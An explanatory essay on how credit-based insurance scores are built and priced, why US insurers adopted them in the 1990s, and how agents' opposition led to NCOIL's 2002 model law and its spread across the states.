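# How insurance credit scoring won acceptance, and what that suggests about complex AI in regulated decisions

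## How insurers set prices and what a credit-based insurance score is

A credit-based insurance score is a number computed from a person's credit report to predict how much their claims, such as those for crashes, thefts or fires, will cost the insurer. Credit bureaus compile the report, which shows the person's credit accounts, how much they owe and whether they have paid on time. Lenders' credit scores use the same information to predict whether a borrower will repay.

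Fair Isaac Corporation, the American scoring firm now called FICO, introduced the first modern insurance score for home policies in 1993 and one for car policies in 1995. FICO estimates that about 95 percent of car insurers and 85 percent of home insurers now use such scores in the states that allow them. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of state insurance regulators, repeats these estimates in *Credit-Based Insurance Scores*, a page it updated in March 2026. Scores became common even though most of the formulas were secret and nobody had established why the scores worked. Regulators now face a similar choice about machine-learned models in insurance, lending, health coverage and hiring.

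### From expected claims to a price

An insurer cannot know what any one customer will claim next year, so it bases prices on the average loss it expects across similar customers. *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) report to Congress, gives the example of a driver with a 1 percent chance of a $10,000 loss, which makes the expected loss $100. That driver will lose either nothing or $10,000, but the average loss across 100,000 similar drivers should be close to $100, so the insurer can charge each of them about $100 plus expenses and profit.

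The pure premium is the average claims cost of insuring one car for one year. It equals claim frequency (how often customers claim) multiplied by claim severity (the average cost of a claim). In the FTC's database of policies from 2000 and 2001, property damage liability cover, which pays for damage a driver does to other people's property, produced about 4.06 claims a year per hundred cars, at an average of $2,053 each. The pure premium was therefore roughly $83.

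An insurer that charged everybody $83 would soon lose its safest customers to any rival that could identify them and charge them less. Insurers therefore group people by characteristics associated with claims, such as age, place of residence and driving history, and they have a strong incentive to keep finding better characteristics. They do this in two steps. In underwriting, the insurer decides whether to accept an applicant and assigns those it accepts to a risk group, which sets a base price. In rating, it adjusts the base price up or down for the applicant's other characteristics, which insurers call rating factors. Some insurers use credit-based insurance scores in underwriting and others use them in rating. The FTC knew of no insurer that used them in both, though the method would allow it.

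Insurers usually calculate a price by multiplying a base price by a series of factors. Suppose a hypothetical driver has a base price of $1,000 a year, a factor of 1.20 for age and a factor of 1.10 for driving record. The price before the credit factor is $1,000 × 1.20 × 1.10 = $1,320. A good score might have a factor of 0.80, which lowers the price to $1,056, while a poor score might have a factor of 1.50, which raises it to $1,980. The two prices differ by $924, although the driver's age, record and car are the same.

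The number of possible prices grows very fast as an insurer adds pricing factors. The Texas Department of Insurance (2005), in a report to the state's legislature on credit scoring, described a hypothetical car insurer with 50 territories, 20 classes of driver and vehicle use, 5 driving-record groups, 10 credit score groups and five smaller factors. That plan has 3.6 million categories but needs only 97 numbers, because the insurer estimates one multiplier for each group within a factor and multiplies nine of them to get a price. Anyone with those numbers and a calculator could work out any price in the plan. This is a large part of what makes traditional insurance pricing readable, and it depends on the factors not interacting. If the right multiplier for a poor credit score differed between young and old drivers, the table would need more numbers.

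### What the law requires of a price

In the United States, the states regulate insurance prices. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 left insurance regulation to them and exempted insurers from federal antitrust law to the extent that the states regulated the business. The states had about three years to act. *Principles of State Insurance Unfair Discrimination Law* (Shapo, 2020) describes how they all passed rating laws, most with the same core requirement that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Shapo is a former regulator and now a lawyer who has worked for clients on these questions. The paper is advocacy, but the history in it is well documented.

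The Arizona Legislature's *20-383. Rate standards* is a typical version. A rate is excessive if it is likely to produce an unreasonably high underwriting profit, or if the expenses behind it are unreasonably high for the service. It is inadequate if it clearly cannot cover projected losses and expenses, since an insurer that charges too little may be unable to pay claims. The third term, "unfairly discriminatory", matters most for credit scoring, and its legal meaning is much narrower than its everyday one. Under the Arizona text, a rate is not unfairly discriminatory if it "reflects equitably the differences in expected losses and expenses". An insurer may therefore charge two drivers different prices if their expected claims differ, but charging different prices to people of the same risk is unfair discrimination.

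Much of the later dispute was about whether the insurer must also explain why the groups differ. Shapo argues that it need not, citing the actuarial profession's standard on risk classification, which lets an actuary use a characteristic that correlates with cost without showing that it causes the cost. The Arizona wording fits that reading because it refers to differences in expected losses but doesn't mention their causes.

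Legislatures do make exceptions, usually by banning insurers outright from sorting people by race, religion or national origin, whatever the claims data show. A neutral-looking factor can still fall more heavily on one group, which lawyers call disparate impact. In 2005 the Texas commissioner, José Montemayor, told legislators that he had no legal basis to ban a practice on that ground alone if claims data supported it and it was neither unfairly nor intentionally discriminatory. NCOIL, the National Conference (today Council) of Insurance Legislators, has since written the *Property/Casualty Insurance Modernization Act* (2026), a model law that state legislatures can adopt in whole or in part. It treats "proxy discrimination" as unfair, but defines it narrowly, as the intentional substitution of a neutral factor for race or a similar trait.

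The three-part standard is nearly universal, but regulators' power to enforce it varies a great deal. Under the NCOIL text, insurers selling to households in a competitive market must file their prices within 30 days after they start charging them, and the commissioner cannot find those prices excessive. By NCOIL's count, 17 states have laws that bar such findings, and five more presume that competition keeps prices reasonable. The 17 included Illinois when NCOIL readopted the text in July 2026, but that is already out of date. On August 4 the governor of Illinois signed bills that let the state's insurance department review and approve changes in home and car rates (Hancock 2026, *Pritzker signs bills allowing state to review insurance rate hikes*) and object to those it finds excessive (Amacher 2026, *Pritzker Signs Bills Giving Insurance Department Power to Overturn Rate Changes*).

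### Building a score

Developers build insurance scores in much the same way as lending scores:

1. They collect a large sample of past policies for which they know the claims. The span in which those claims could have happened is the exposure period.
2. They attach to each policy the customer's credit information as it stood at the start of that period.
3. They fit a statistical model that predicts the claims from the credit information.
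4. If the relationship looks stable over time, they apply the model to the credit reports of new customers.

The timing in the second step matters because a bad crash can ruin someone's finances. Credit data from the end of the period would partly reflect the consequences of claims, making the model look better at forecasting than it is.

The inputs fall into five groups. The table combines the FTC's list of typical inputs with the weights FICO gives for its own insurance score. The NAIC, the regulators' association, lists those weights for consumers in *Credit-Based Insurance Scores Aren't the Same as a Credit Score*.

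| Family | Typical measures | Usual effect | Weight in FICO's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | Late payments, debts in collection, bankruptcies and court judgments | Lower the score | 40% |
| Debt | Balances relative to credit limits | High ratios lower it | 30% |
| Length of history | Age of the oldest account, average age of all accounts | Older accounts raise it | 15% |
| New credit sought | Lenders' inquiries, newly opened accounts | Lower it | 10% |
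| Types of credit | Store and oil-company cards; share of accounts that are major bank cards or mortgages | The first lower it, the second raises it | 5% |

The score does not use race, sex, marital status, age, income, occupation or address. Age and address can still affect the price, because many insurers use them as separate rating factors. Scoring formulas differ between insurers. One insurer counts the age of the oldest account and another the average age, and some ignore the type of credit. MetLife had a system that used combinations of items in the credit report to assign applicants to risk categories without calculating a score. So the same person can rank well with one company and badly with another.

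Developers also differ in what they build the model to predict. The simplest target is claim frequency, which suits cases where credit information is related to how often people claim but only weakly related to the size of their claims. Others predict the pure premium, the total claims cost, and must then account for everything else that affects cost, such as age and driving record. They can either scale each customer's losses by the risk those other factors indicate before modeling credit, or put the credit variables and the other factors into one large model. The large model can capture interactions. For example, the age of the oldest account might be less informative for a 20-year-old than for a 50-year-old. However, the large model may not produce a separate credit score.

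The most common target, according to the FTC, was the loss ratio, which is claims paid divided by premiums received. In an invented example, an insurer splits its customers into those with poor credit reports and those with good ones, and each group pays $1,000,000 in premiums. The first group costs $900,000 in claims and the second $450,000, so their loss ratios are 0.90 and 0.45. Together they cost $1,350,000 on premiums of $2,000,000, a ratio of 0.675. Dividing each group's ratio by the overall one gives the indicated factors, 0.90 / 0.675 ≈ 1.33 and 0.45 / 0.675 ≈ 0.67. If the insurer applies them and nobody leaves, the first group pays about $1,333,000 and the second about $667,000. Both groups then have a loss ratio of 0.675. The insurer's total premium income is unchanged, but about $333,000 of it now comes from customers with poor credit instead of those with good credit.

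The loss ratio is useful because the premium already reflects age, driving record and the other factors, so any remaining difference between the groups is something the old prices missed. That holds only if the old prices were right about those other factors. The method also works less well once insurers have been using scores for a while, because the premiums in the data then already include the effect the developer wants to measure.

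The usual tool for all this is the generalized linear model (GLM), a regression method that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Holding the others constant matters because the factors overlap. Young drivers have had less time to build a credit history, and they also crash more often. A simple comparison of long and short credit histories would therefore blame the credit report for some of the effect of age. In the form that insurers commonly use, the model works with the logarithm of expected claims and adds up one term per factor:

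log(expected claims) = base term + age term + driving-record term + score term

Undoing the logarithm turns the sum into a product, which gives the multiplying factors in a rating plan. The invented driver's factors of 1.20 and 1.10 correspond to terms of about 0.182 and 0.095, which add up to about 0.278. Undoing the logarithm gives 1.32, as before. Fitting the model means finding the terms that best match the claims in the data, given an assumption about how claims scatter around their average. The Texas Department of Insurance modeled the number of claims with a Poisson distribution, a standard choice for counts of rare events, and their size with a gamma distribution. The FTC modeled total claim dollars with a Tweedie distribution, which allows for many customers with no claims and a long tail of customers with costly ones.

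The FTC built its own score and published it, so outsiders can see what such a formula contains. *Credit-Based Insurance Scores*, a set of slides by Leary, one of the economists on the study, describes the procedure. The team first fitted a GLM on the ordinary non-credit factors and used it to adjust each customer's claims for those factors. It then divided each of 180 credit variables into bands using a mechanical rule rather than human judgment. Next, it added variables to a regression one at a time, according to how much each improved the prediction. Finally, it refitted the GLM with the ordinary factors and the selected credit variables together, and took the scorecard from the credit terms.

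Fifteen variables survived. Each has a few bands, each band has a factor, and a person's score is the product of their fifteen factors. High scores mean low predicted claims. Three of the fifteen give the flavor:

- Having no serious delinquency or adverse public record of certain kinds earns 1.14, and having one or more earns 1.00.
- Having no account with a balance above 75 percent of its limit earns 1.25, and having six or more earns 1.00.
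- Having no account at least 30 days late in the past year earns 1.36, and having ten or more earns 1.00.

Someone in the best band on all three gets 1.14 × 1.25 × 1.36 ≈ 1.94, and someone in the worst band on all three gets 1.00. If they match on the other twelve, the model predicts that the first person's claims will cost about 52 percent as much as the second's. The NAIC's consumer guide describes scores as weighted numbers that add up to a three-digit total. That is similar to multiplying factors, because adding the logarithms of factors gives the logarithm of their product.

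### Secret, complex or unexplained

People who object that a model is "less interpretable" may mean any of three things. The formula may be secret, so outsiders cannot inspect it. It may be so complex that even someone who has it cannot follow how it turns inputs into an output. Or it may be unclear, even to someone who can follow every step, why those inputs predict the outcome. Publishing the formula solves only the first problem. Simplifying it helps with the second, but only research into causes can explain why the inputs predict the outcome.

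Insurers kept their scoring models largely secret, though more from the public than from regulators. They told the FTC that they compete by predicting risk and did not want to show rivals their models. Some states required publication, and most insurers responded by using different models in those states. ChoicePoint, a data company that sold scores to insurers, was the notable exception and made several of its models public. Even the FTC's own scorecard gives several variables only a label like "Variable A" and a general description, because ChoicePoint supplied the variables and regarded some of the descriptions as its property.

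Regulators can learn more about an insurer's credit scoring than the public can, and customers learn the least. Alabama, for instance, requires an insurer that uses credit scoring to file the model with the insurance commissioner, according to NAIC's *Use of Credit Reports/Scoring in Underwriting* (2025). Under the NCOIL text on rates, the public can inspect filings except for whatever the insurer marks as confidential, proprietary or a trade secret. The Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance's *Understanding How Insurance Companies Use Credit Information* warns applicants that they may learn only which price tier, or which company within an insurance group, their score qualifies them for.

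The kind of model that became public was only mildly complex. Anyone can work out an FTC score by hand in a few minutes. Still, one line of its table gives a better score to people who have been delinquent on a certain kind of account (1.00) than to people who have such an account and have kept it clean (0.78). Read alone, that looks like a mistake. The FTC explains that another line already penalizes delinquencies in general, so this one only records that this kind of delinquency is a milder sign than other kinds. Individual factors can mislead even in a fifteen-line table, because each measures an effect with all the others held constant. Insurers that let credit variables interact with the rest of the rating plan had models that were harder to interpret. Even these were much simpler than a machine-learned model such as a set of boosted decision trees, where an algorithm finds the interactions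 and there may be thousands of them.

The FTC reviewed several explanations for why credit history predicts insurance claims, including that people who are careful with money are also careful with cars, and that financial stress leads to worse driving or to more claims for small damage. It concluded in 2007 that the evidence did not show which of them, if any, was right. Texas regulators had earlier pointed out that most people can see why a driving record would predict future claims, but not why a credit report would.

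In a 2002 report to the NAIC, the American Academy of Actuaries responded to this objection by pointing out that past accidents do not cause future ones either, and that insurers use them because drivers who have had accidents tend, as a group, to have more. The point is correct, but it doesn't quite answer the objection. Nearly everybody accepts that an accident record reveals how someone drives, but there were several competing explanations for the link between credit and claims. Which one is true affects whether the practice seems fair, since a score that measures carefulness is easier to defend than one that measures having been laid off. The rating laws did not force anyone to settle which explanation was true, because an insurer could satisfy them by showing that the groups differed in cost.

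## How scores spread before lawmakers noticed, 1980s to 2002

Insurers used credit reports long before they could buy credit scores. Kiviat's *Credit Scoring in the United States* (2019) recounts that credit bureaus have supplied files to insurers for more than a century, and that the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 made this a permitted use. At first insurers made little use of the files, though some refused home policies to anyone who had recently gone bankrupt. In the early 1980s, according to the FTC, insurers began to test whether the rest of the report also helped them judge risk, and by the early 1990s they were using it more formally, though still with fairly simple rules.

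Fair Isaac's scores of 1993 and 1995 replaced such rules with a single number, and ChoicePoint released a rival car score at about the same time. Both car scores predicted loss ratios, so an insurer could add one to its existing prices without rebuilding its rating plan. Some insurers then developed their own scores, which required a large record of claims, a lot of computing and specialist staff. In 2006 a Fair Isaac representative counted only six companies that used their own score. They must have been very large, because insurers with their own scores held half the market among companies that used scores, according to industry estimates. About two thirds of the other companies bought ChoicePoint's score and one third bought Fair Isaac's.

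### Why rivals had to copy

Two technical changes made scores easier to build and use. During the 1990s actuaries adopted generalized linear models, which helped them separate the effect of credit from that of the other rating factors. Insurers also began merging data from across their companies into single databases that held the claims, premiums and driver details for each policy.

Those changes made scores practical, but the FTC gave more weight to competition and to insurers' own experience that scores worked. Its main example was Progressive, an Ohio company known for insuring high-risk drivers. A company history, *Progressive Corporation*, dates the insurer's advantage to the 1950s, when Progressive began spending far more than its competitors on collecting and analyzing accident data. Progressive used the data to find the safest high-risk drivers and price their policies more accurately.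 In the early 1990s it applied the same skill to ordinary drivers, looking for those whom other insurers charged too much for their risk and offering them the same cover for less.

*Cream Skimming* (Cather 2018) models this process. To take an invented example, suppose an established insurer has 1,000 customers who look identical on age, driving record and territory. Leaving expenses aside, it charges each of them $800, their average cost. Half have good credit reports and cost $600 each. The other half have poor reports and cost $1,000 each, but the insurer doesn't know this because it has never looked at credit reports.

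A newcomer that uses credit data offers the customers with good credit a price of $700. They save $100 each, and the newcomer earns $100 on each. If 200 of them switch, the old insurer keeps 300 customers who cost $600 each and 500 who cost $1,000 each. Its average cost rises to $850, but it still charges $800. If it raises everyone's price to $850, the newcomer's offer becomes more attractive and more of the good customers leave. If all 500 go, the average cost reaches $1,000. The old insurer can't explain the losses from its own data, because the customers who stayed have the same ages, driving records and territories as those who left. To stop losing money without being left with only the expensive customers, it needs the credit data too.

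Insurers could use credit scores without knowing why good credit goes with fewer claims. An insurer that waited for an explanation would have lost its best customers to competitors that were already using scores.

How much of this pressure came from Progressive is less certain. The FTC's account of the company's move into insuring ordinary drivers, which relied on a published business school case, mentions sophisticated risk prediction but not how much of it was based on credit data. The FTC also thought that rivals had reason to adopt the new methods anyway, and that Progressive probably made them move faster. Progressive's revenue rose from $1.39 billion in 1989 to $5.29 billion in 1998, and by 1999 it was the fifth largest car insurer in the country, according to another history, *The Progressive Corporation*. But it had also started to advertise for the first time in 1994, as the business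 case *Progressive Insurance* (2017) notes, so better pricing doesn't explain all of that growth.

Some insurers copied their rivals carelessly. Richard Rambeck, a former trade editor, wrote in Insurance Journal's *Sledgehammers at 40 Paces* (2003) that almost every insurer had introduced a scoring system for fear of falling behind, and that some had no idea what they were doing. He said one company's "credit score" was just the name of the applicant's mortgage lender. This is a columnist's anecdote, but it fits the incentives, since a company that fears losing its best customers next year has a stronger reason to adopt a system quickly than to check that it works.

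Insurers' adoption of credit scoring was nearly complete before most legislatures had considered it. A 2001 study by the consulting firm Conning found that 92 of the 100 largest personal car insurers used credit data in underwriting or rating, according to Insurance Journal's *IIAA Urges Consumer-Friendly Credit Scoring* (2002). By 2007 the fifteen largest car insurers, which together held 72 percent of the market in 2005, all used scores.

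### What lending had already settled

Lenders had taken much longer to accept scoring. In 1941 David Durand, a doctoral student, analyzed installment loans from several dozen banks and finance companies to find which borrower traits best separated good loans from bad. He found that the size of the down payment mattered more than income, and that women were better risks than men. His work interested academics, but lenders mostly ignored it. In the late 1950s Fair Isaac offered custom-built scorecards to 50 lenders and received one reply.

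Some of the resistance came from credit managers, who believed their job was mainly to judge an applicant's character. Paper loan records were also an obstacle, because Fair Isaac had to collect and digitize them by hand. Computers removed that obstacle in the 1960s, when credit bureaus began putting their files into standard electronic form.

Then federal law gave lenders a reason to prefer scores. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its amendments barred lenders from considering sex, marital status, race and national origin. The Federal Reserve's rules for carrying out the Act distinguished "statistically sound" methods from all other ways of making lending decisions. Kiviat argues that this pushed lenders toward scores as a defense against accusations of prejudice. By the end of the 1970s, lenders used scoring in 20 to 30 percent of credit decisions. In 1995, the year Fair Isaac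 introduced its car insurance score, the mortgage buyer Freddie Mac told lenders that it would use FICO scores to classify home loans.

Most of the work was therefore done before insurers started. Credit files were standardized and computerized, an experienced vendor was selling scores, and under federal rules, sound statistics were already an acceptable basis for treating people differently. This probably helps explain why a change that took lenders more than thirty years took insurers less than a decade.

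The precedent had two weaknesses, though. First, lenders could no longer use race, but they could use facts that correlated with it, such as postal codes, and a complicated model made these proxies harder to spot. Second, the link between the data and the outcome was obvious in lending, because someone who has missed loan payments seems likely to miss more. Insurers borrowed the method and much of its legitimacy to predict claims, whose link to credit history was far from obvious.

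### Who can organize against a score

Women's groups fought insurers over sex-based pricing for years, but their campaign over credit faded soon after lenders adopted scoring. The sociologists Greta Krippner and Daniel Hirschman offered an explanation in 2022 and restated it in an exchange with their critics, *Comment and Reply* (Brubaker, Fourcade and colleagues, 2025).

Traditional insurance pricing puts people into visible classes. One pricing table from 1979 had a cell for unmarried women aged 20 with driver training who drove for pleasure or on a farm. Everyone in that cell got the same multiplier, and any of them could recognize herself in the description and find others like her. A credit scorecard gives points for many separate attributes and adds them up. Two people can reach the same total for different reasons, one because of late payments and the other because of a short credit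 history. Since they have little in common besides the score, Krippner and Hirschman expect them to find it harder to organize than members of a traditional class.

Krippner and Hirschman's insurance example is the campaign by the National Organization for Women (NOW) in Pennsylvania. In 1986, after the state had stopped insurers from using sex to price car cover, NOW filed a complaint against State Farm, and the case also involved Nationwide, Allstate and Liberty Mutual. NOW argued that women still paid too much because they drove fewer miles and prices did not properly reflect that. Krippner and Hirschman argue that the campaign could continue because differences between men and women were still visible in the other categories in the pricing table. Other movements also challenged insurers' classes, including the HIV/AIDS activists whom Bunker (2014) describes in *Industry Warriors*. In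 lending, by contrast, NOW disbanded its credit task force late in 1979, only a few years after scoring took hold.

Women may instead have stopped campaigning over credit because they had won a law. Krippner and Hirschman reply that feminists at the time understood that scoring let discrimination continue by other means. They may be right, but comparing two industries with different laws can't rule out that winning the law ended the campaign.

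Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy, two other sociologists in the exchange, make a more basic objection. They take a table of car accidents that sorts people into eight groups by sex, town or country, and seatbelt use. From the same data they can calculate a risk factor for each group or a set of points for each attribute, and convert one into the other. They argue that if classes and attributes are two views of the same data, the choice between them cannot by itself decide whether people organize. They think it matters more that modern data is vast, records behavior and updates constantly. Krippner and Hirschman accept the mathematics but answer that people experience the categories rather than the equations, and that custom and regulation tie insurers to stable classes. They also softened their claim that scoring makes collective action impossible, saying instead that it makes such action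 less likely.

Insurance credit scoring is a useful case for this argument because it made a score built from many attributes part of a price built from classes. People organized against it within about six years of the first car insurance score. Insurance agents led the opposition, rather than customers with low scores. The agents already had associations, lobbyists and a reason to be angry.

### The agents' revolt

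In PropertyCasualty360's 2003 article *Credit Scoring Education Efforts Pay Off*, Sean McManamy of the American Insurance Association, a trade group, acknowledged that insurers had started using scores about seven years earlier and "didn't do a very good job of telling anybody about it". Agents were used to explaining premiums by things like anti-lock brakes or a nearby fire station. When longstanding customers called about increases, the agents couldn't explain them.

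Writing for the insurance publisher IRMI, Olson (2002) imagined a typical case. A retired carpenter with no tickets or accidents in three years opens a renewal bill and finds a large increase, partly because he pays cash and so has a thin credit file. Washington State's insurance commissioner received hundreds of real complaints, many from women with credit problems after a divorce and from people who had lost their jobs in the downturn. The Fair Credit Reporting Act already required insurers to send customers an adverse action notice when a credit report led to a worse decision. Insurers had to name the bureau that supplied the report, but they did not have to give their reasons. Yet in Rough Notes' *Critical Issue Report*, from May 2002, the leader of the largest association of independent agents said that insurers rarely told consumers what part credit played. Either insurers failed to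 send many of the notices, or the notices contained too little information to be useful.

Agents disagreed over whether to ban credit scoring. An association of Allstate agents opposed any use of credit in insurance. Its newsletter editor, Rod Guilmette, complained that the formulas were secret and that the studies behind them did not establish causation. He asked how people would react if a mortgage lender charged an extra percentage point for two speeding tickets. PropertyCasualty360's *Reform Auto Insurance, Agents Tell State Pols* (2002) reported that the main independent agents' association opposed a total ban and blamed the controversy on companies that had relied on credit rigidly and exclusively. Insurance Journal's *Agents' Credit-Based Insurance Score Bill Introduced in Missouri* (2002) reported that Missouri agents backed a bill to restrict scores without banning them.

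McManamy said that agents' groups had been the driving force behind the bills to ban insurers from using credit at all. He had an interest in presenting the revolt as a misunderstanding that better communication would clear up. But Rambeck, a scathing critic of the insurers, also thought agents' complaints had influenced lawmakers more than consumers' complaints had.

A few states had acted earlier. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts kept scores out of car insurance, and Maryland did not let car insurers decide on credit alone. Elsewhere, lawmakers took up the issue suddenly. By February 12, 2002, 21 states had bills to ban or restrict scores, according to an insurers' association cited in Insurance Journal's *Twenty-One States Introduce Bills to Ban, Restrict Use of Credit-Based Scoring* (2002). The Baltimore Sun (2002) reported that the fight in Maryland set "agents against agents" and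 insurers against insurers, and that the chairman of the House committee handling the bill said the practice had "gotten totally out of control".

By the end of the year, legislators had introduced bills in 28 states, and five states had passed laws. According to McManamy, none of the bills for a complete ban succeeded. The timing helped insurers, because a ban in 2002 would have forced nearly every large insurer in a state to reprice its customers, raising premiums for the many who had benefited from scores. Progressive, meanwhile, had promised to tell customers about its use of credit and to stop refusing or canceling coverage because of a customer's credit.

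In November 2002 the Pennsylvania Senate rejected a last-minute attempt to ban credit-based scores in car insurance (Insurance Journal, *Pa. Senate Rejects Ban on Use of Credit-Based Scores*, 2002). That month, four associations of insurers urged NCOIL, an organization of state legislators, to pass a model law that would regulate the scores but keep them legal (Insurance Journal, *Insurers, Agents Urge NCOIL to Pass Model Act on Credit-Based Scoring*, 2002).

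## The compromise law of 2002 and the campaign behind it

NCOIL's model laws take effect only where a state legislature enacts them. In one letter, NCOIL called itself "an ardent supporter of state insurance regulation". In November 2002 it already had a draft law on credit reports, but insurers wanted a substitute sponsored by Tim Osmond, an Illinois Republican and insurance agent, and Craig Eiland, a Texas Democrat.

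The substitute came out of a deal between insurers and agents, as an American Insurance Association lobbyist told Insurance Journal. The main independent agents' association said it had helped develop the text, and NAMIC, which represents mutual insurers, said it had been "instrumental", according to PropertyCasualty360's *New Tally Of Credit-Based Insurance Scoring Laws* (2004). How far consumers took part is disputed. Insurance Journal's *Model Credit Bill Scores Big* (2003) mentioned the cooperation of consumer groups, but the Center for Economic Justice, a consumer advocacy group, says it testified and NCOIL ignored all its recommendations.

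The committee passed the substitute in San Francisco on November 22, 2002, by 20 votes to 5. The Center for Economic Justice's *Review of NCOIL Insurance Scoring Model* (2009) lists each member's vote and occupation. Seven of the 25 worked or had worked in insurance, including Allstate's counsel in Georgia, and all seven voted yes. The text would still have passed by 13 to 5 without them, but their presence suggests that the forum had close ties to the industry. Insurance Journal's *NCOIL Adopts Credit Scoring Model, Stalls Aftermarket Parts Model* (2002) reported that legislators at the same meeting voted down a proposal to pay for consumer representatives to attend. The National Association of Independent Insurers (NAII), a trade group, had written to the legislators beforehand that "as elected officials you are the ultimate consumer advocates".

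An NCOIL spokesperson called the law "kind of a median point" in Insurance Journal's *Will Model Credit Bill Score Victories Around the Country* (2003). It fell between a ban and the existing position, in which little besides federal credit-reporting law limited insurers' use of credit scores. Insurers accepted the compromise because they feared that other states would follow Maryland, which had banned scores from home insurance earlier in 2002. They were also in a hurry because more than 30 legislatures expected to take up the issue in 2003, and NAMIC warned that a text adopted in February would miss most of their filing deadlines.

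### What the law required

Under the best-known rule, an insurer may not refuse, cancel or decline to renew a policy, or set its renewal price, solely on the basis of credit information. However, NCOIL's *Model Act Regarding Use of Credit Information in Personal Insurance* (2005) doesn't set a minimum weight for the other factors. The hypothetical driver from earlier would pay $1,056 with a good score and $1,980 with a poor one, and the $924 difference is lawful because the insurer has also considered age and driving record. García (2006), in *Score Wars*, a report for Consumers Union, the publisher of Consumer Reports, pointed out that credit is never an insurer's only factor. The rule mainly affected companies that turned away everyone below a cutoff score, and even they could comply by considering one other factor.

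In March 2003 a task force of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings together mostly conservative state legislators and companies to write model bills, adopted a looser version. A critics' website has a copy, titled *Model Act Regarding the Use of Credit Information in Personal Insurance Exposed*. ALEC's text let an insurer refuse someone based on credit alone if one of its affiliates would sell that person a policy. ALEC's *Resolution Concerning the Use of Credit Information in Personal Insurance* (2013) endorsed the NCOIL law and opposed bans.

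NCOIL's law also limits what goes into a score. Insurers may not use income, gender, address, postal code, ethnic group, religion, marital status or nationality. Scores already left these out, so the rule changed little, and it doesn't cover credit items that correlate with race or income. Insurers also may not count against customers any inquiries they did not start, inquiries about insurance, or debts in collection that carry a medical code. Several mortgage inquiries within 30 days count as one, as do several car-loan inquiries, so customers aren't penalized for shopping around. According to the Center for Economic Justice, score developers had already made these changes to the treatment of inquiries and medical debts after complaints about lending scores, and the medical code catches only a small fraction of collections for medical bills.

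People with little or no credit history were a harder case, because insurers said they had some of the highest losses. The law gives an insurer three options. It can treat such people as having neutral credit, ignore credit for them, or show the commissioner that missing credit information relates to risk and get approval to price accordingly. The insurer itself defines "neutral", so a company that doubles its base price and then offers discounts for good credit could call several very different prices neutral. Still, insurers disliked this provision, which suggests that it constrained them. Insurance Journal's *N.D. Enacts NCOIL Insurance Scoring Model; Kan. Bill Sent To Governor* (2003) reported that NAII had lobbied "vigorously", without success, to keep Kansas from dropping the third option, and was objecting to the need for approval in Illinois.

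The next rules deal with outdated or incorrect credit information. An insurer that charges more because of credit must use a report or score from the last 90 days. It must generally update this information at least every 36 months, and customers can ask for a new score once a year. If a credit bureau finds an error through the federal dispute process, the insurer must reprice the policy within 30 days of hearing about it. The insurer must also refund any overpayment, but only for the last 12 months or the policy period, whichever is shorter, even if the customer overpaid for longer.

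The law requires insurers to disclose that they may check applicants' credit. If the credit check leads to a worse decision, the insurer must describe up to four main reasons, and "poor credit history" is too vague to count. On paper, this went well beyond the federal notice, which named the credit bureau but gave no reasons. But the law also accepts any standardized explanation from a credit bureau or score vendor. The Center for Economic Justice compared two reasons for a price increase. A driver who is told about two at-fault claims knows what happened, but one who is told "too many retail accounts" doesn't know how many is too many.

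Insurers must file their scoring models with the state's insurance department, which must treat them as trade secrets, so the commissioner can examine the formula but the public can't. Insurers may include claims data to justify the use of credit, but they don't have to. The Center for Economic Justice called the secrecy pointless, since insurers kept using scores in several states that published the models. But the FTC found that most insurers used different models in those states to avoid helping their rivals. The Center's argument does get some support from TransUnion, one of the big credit bureaus, which had dropped its own claim to secrecy by 2009.

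Finally, the law requires an insurer to cover an agent's legal liability for obtaining or using credit information, as long as the agent followed the insurer's procedures and the law. The Center for Economic Justice said agents received this protection in exchange for their endorsement. Agents probably also gained from a rule that stops credit bureaus from selling information gathered through insurance inquiries, such as a policy's expiration date, because competitors could use that date to time their sales calls.

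### The exception for misfortune

The 2002 text made no exception for people whose credit had suffered because of illness, job loss or divorce. State legislators added exceptions themselves, and by early 2006 seven states that had adopted the model (Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Montana, New Mexico, Texas and Virginia) had one in some form. García writes that in many cases the exception was a compromise to get the bill passed. NCOIL then added a clause that let each state choose the events. In July 2009, during the economic crisis, it wrote a full list of events into the model law.

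The list, which is still in NCOIL's *Model Act* (2025), covers declared catastrophes, serious illness or injury, the death of a spouse, child or parent, divorce or the loss of alimony, identity theft, involuntary unemployment of three months or more, and military deployment overseas. Insurers may add other events. A customer whose credit information has been directly influenced by one of these events can ask in writing for a "reasonable exception". The insurer may require documents and proof that the event had a direct and meaningful impact on that information, and may reject requests made more than 60 days after the application or renewal.

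This provision requires insurers to grant reasonable exceptions, tell customers that these exist, and answer within 30 days of receiving sufficient documents. The Center for Economic Justice went too far when it said the provision didn't require insurers to do anything, but the law doesn't define "reasonable" and gives customers no new right to sue. García objected to the state versions on more practical grounds, because each customer had to know about the exception and apply alone, even after a hurricane had hit a whole city.

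García also argued that if insurers can price exempted customers fairly without credit information, they can price everyone that way. That doesn't follow, because an insurer can absorb some inaccuracy on a few exempted customers without much effect on its other prices, but dropping credit information for everyone would change nearly every price it charges.

### From one state to forty-eight

North Dakota was the first state to enact a law based entirely on the model, in April 2003. Nebraska followed that month and kept the model's title (Nebraska Legislature, *Legislative Bill 487*, 2003). By May 1, NAMIC counted nine states that had adopted the model, according to Insurance Journal's *NCOIL Credit-Based Scoring Model Reportedly Gaining Momentum* (2003). Illinois became the thirteenth on July 9, according to Hays (2003), in *NCOIL Credit Score Bill Is Law In 13 States*, and by September there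 were 15. Of the 19 states that had passed new laws that year by July, only Virginia and Alaska were slightly stricter than the model, according to Insurance Journal's *Most States Opt for Limited Regulation of Insurance Scoring* (2003).

Trade groups later differed on how many states followed the model. In June 2004 the Property Casualty Insurers Association of America (PCI), which NAII and another trade group had just merged to form, counted 19. Its spokesman called the figure "subject to interpretation" (Hays, 2004, *PCI Says Insurers Ahead In Credit Score Fight*). Four months later NAMIC counted 27, although most legislatures had finished their sessions before PCI's count. PCI counted Oregon as following the model, while NAMIC listed it among the states with a prohibition.

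NAMIC's method became standard because the FTC relied on its surveys. The FTC found that, as of June 2006, 27 states had copied the model or adopted very similar rules, and another 21 had adopted some of the same types of restrictions. Only Pennsylvania and Vermont had no rules.

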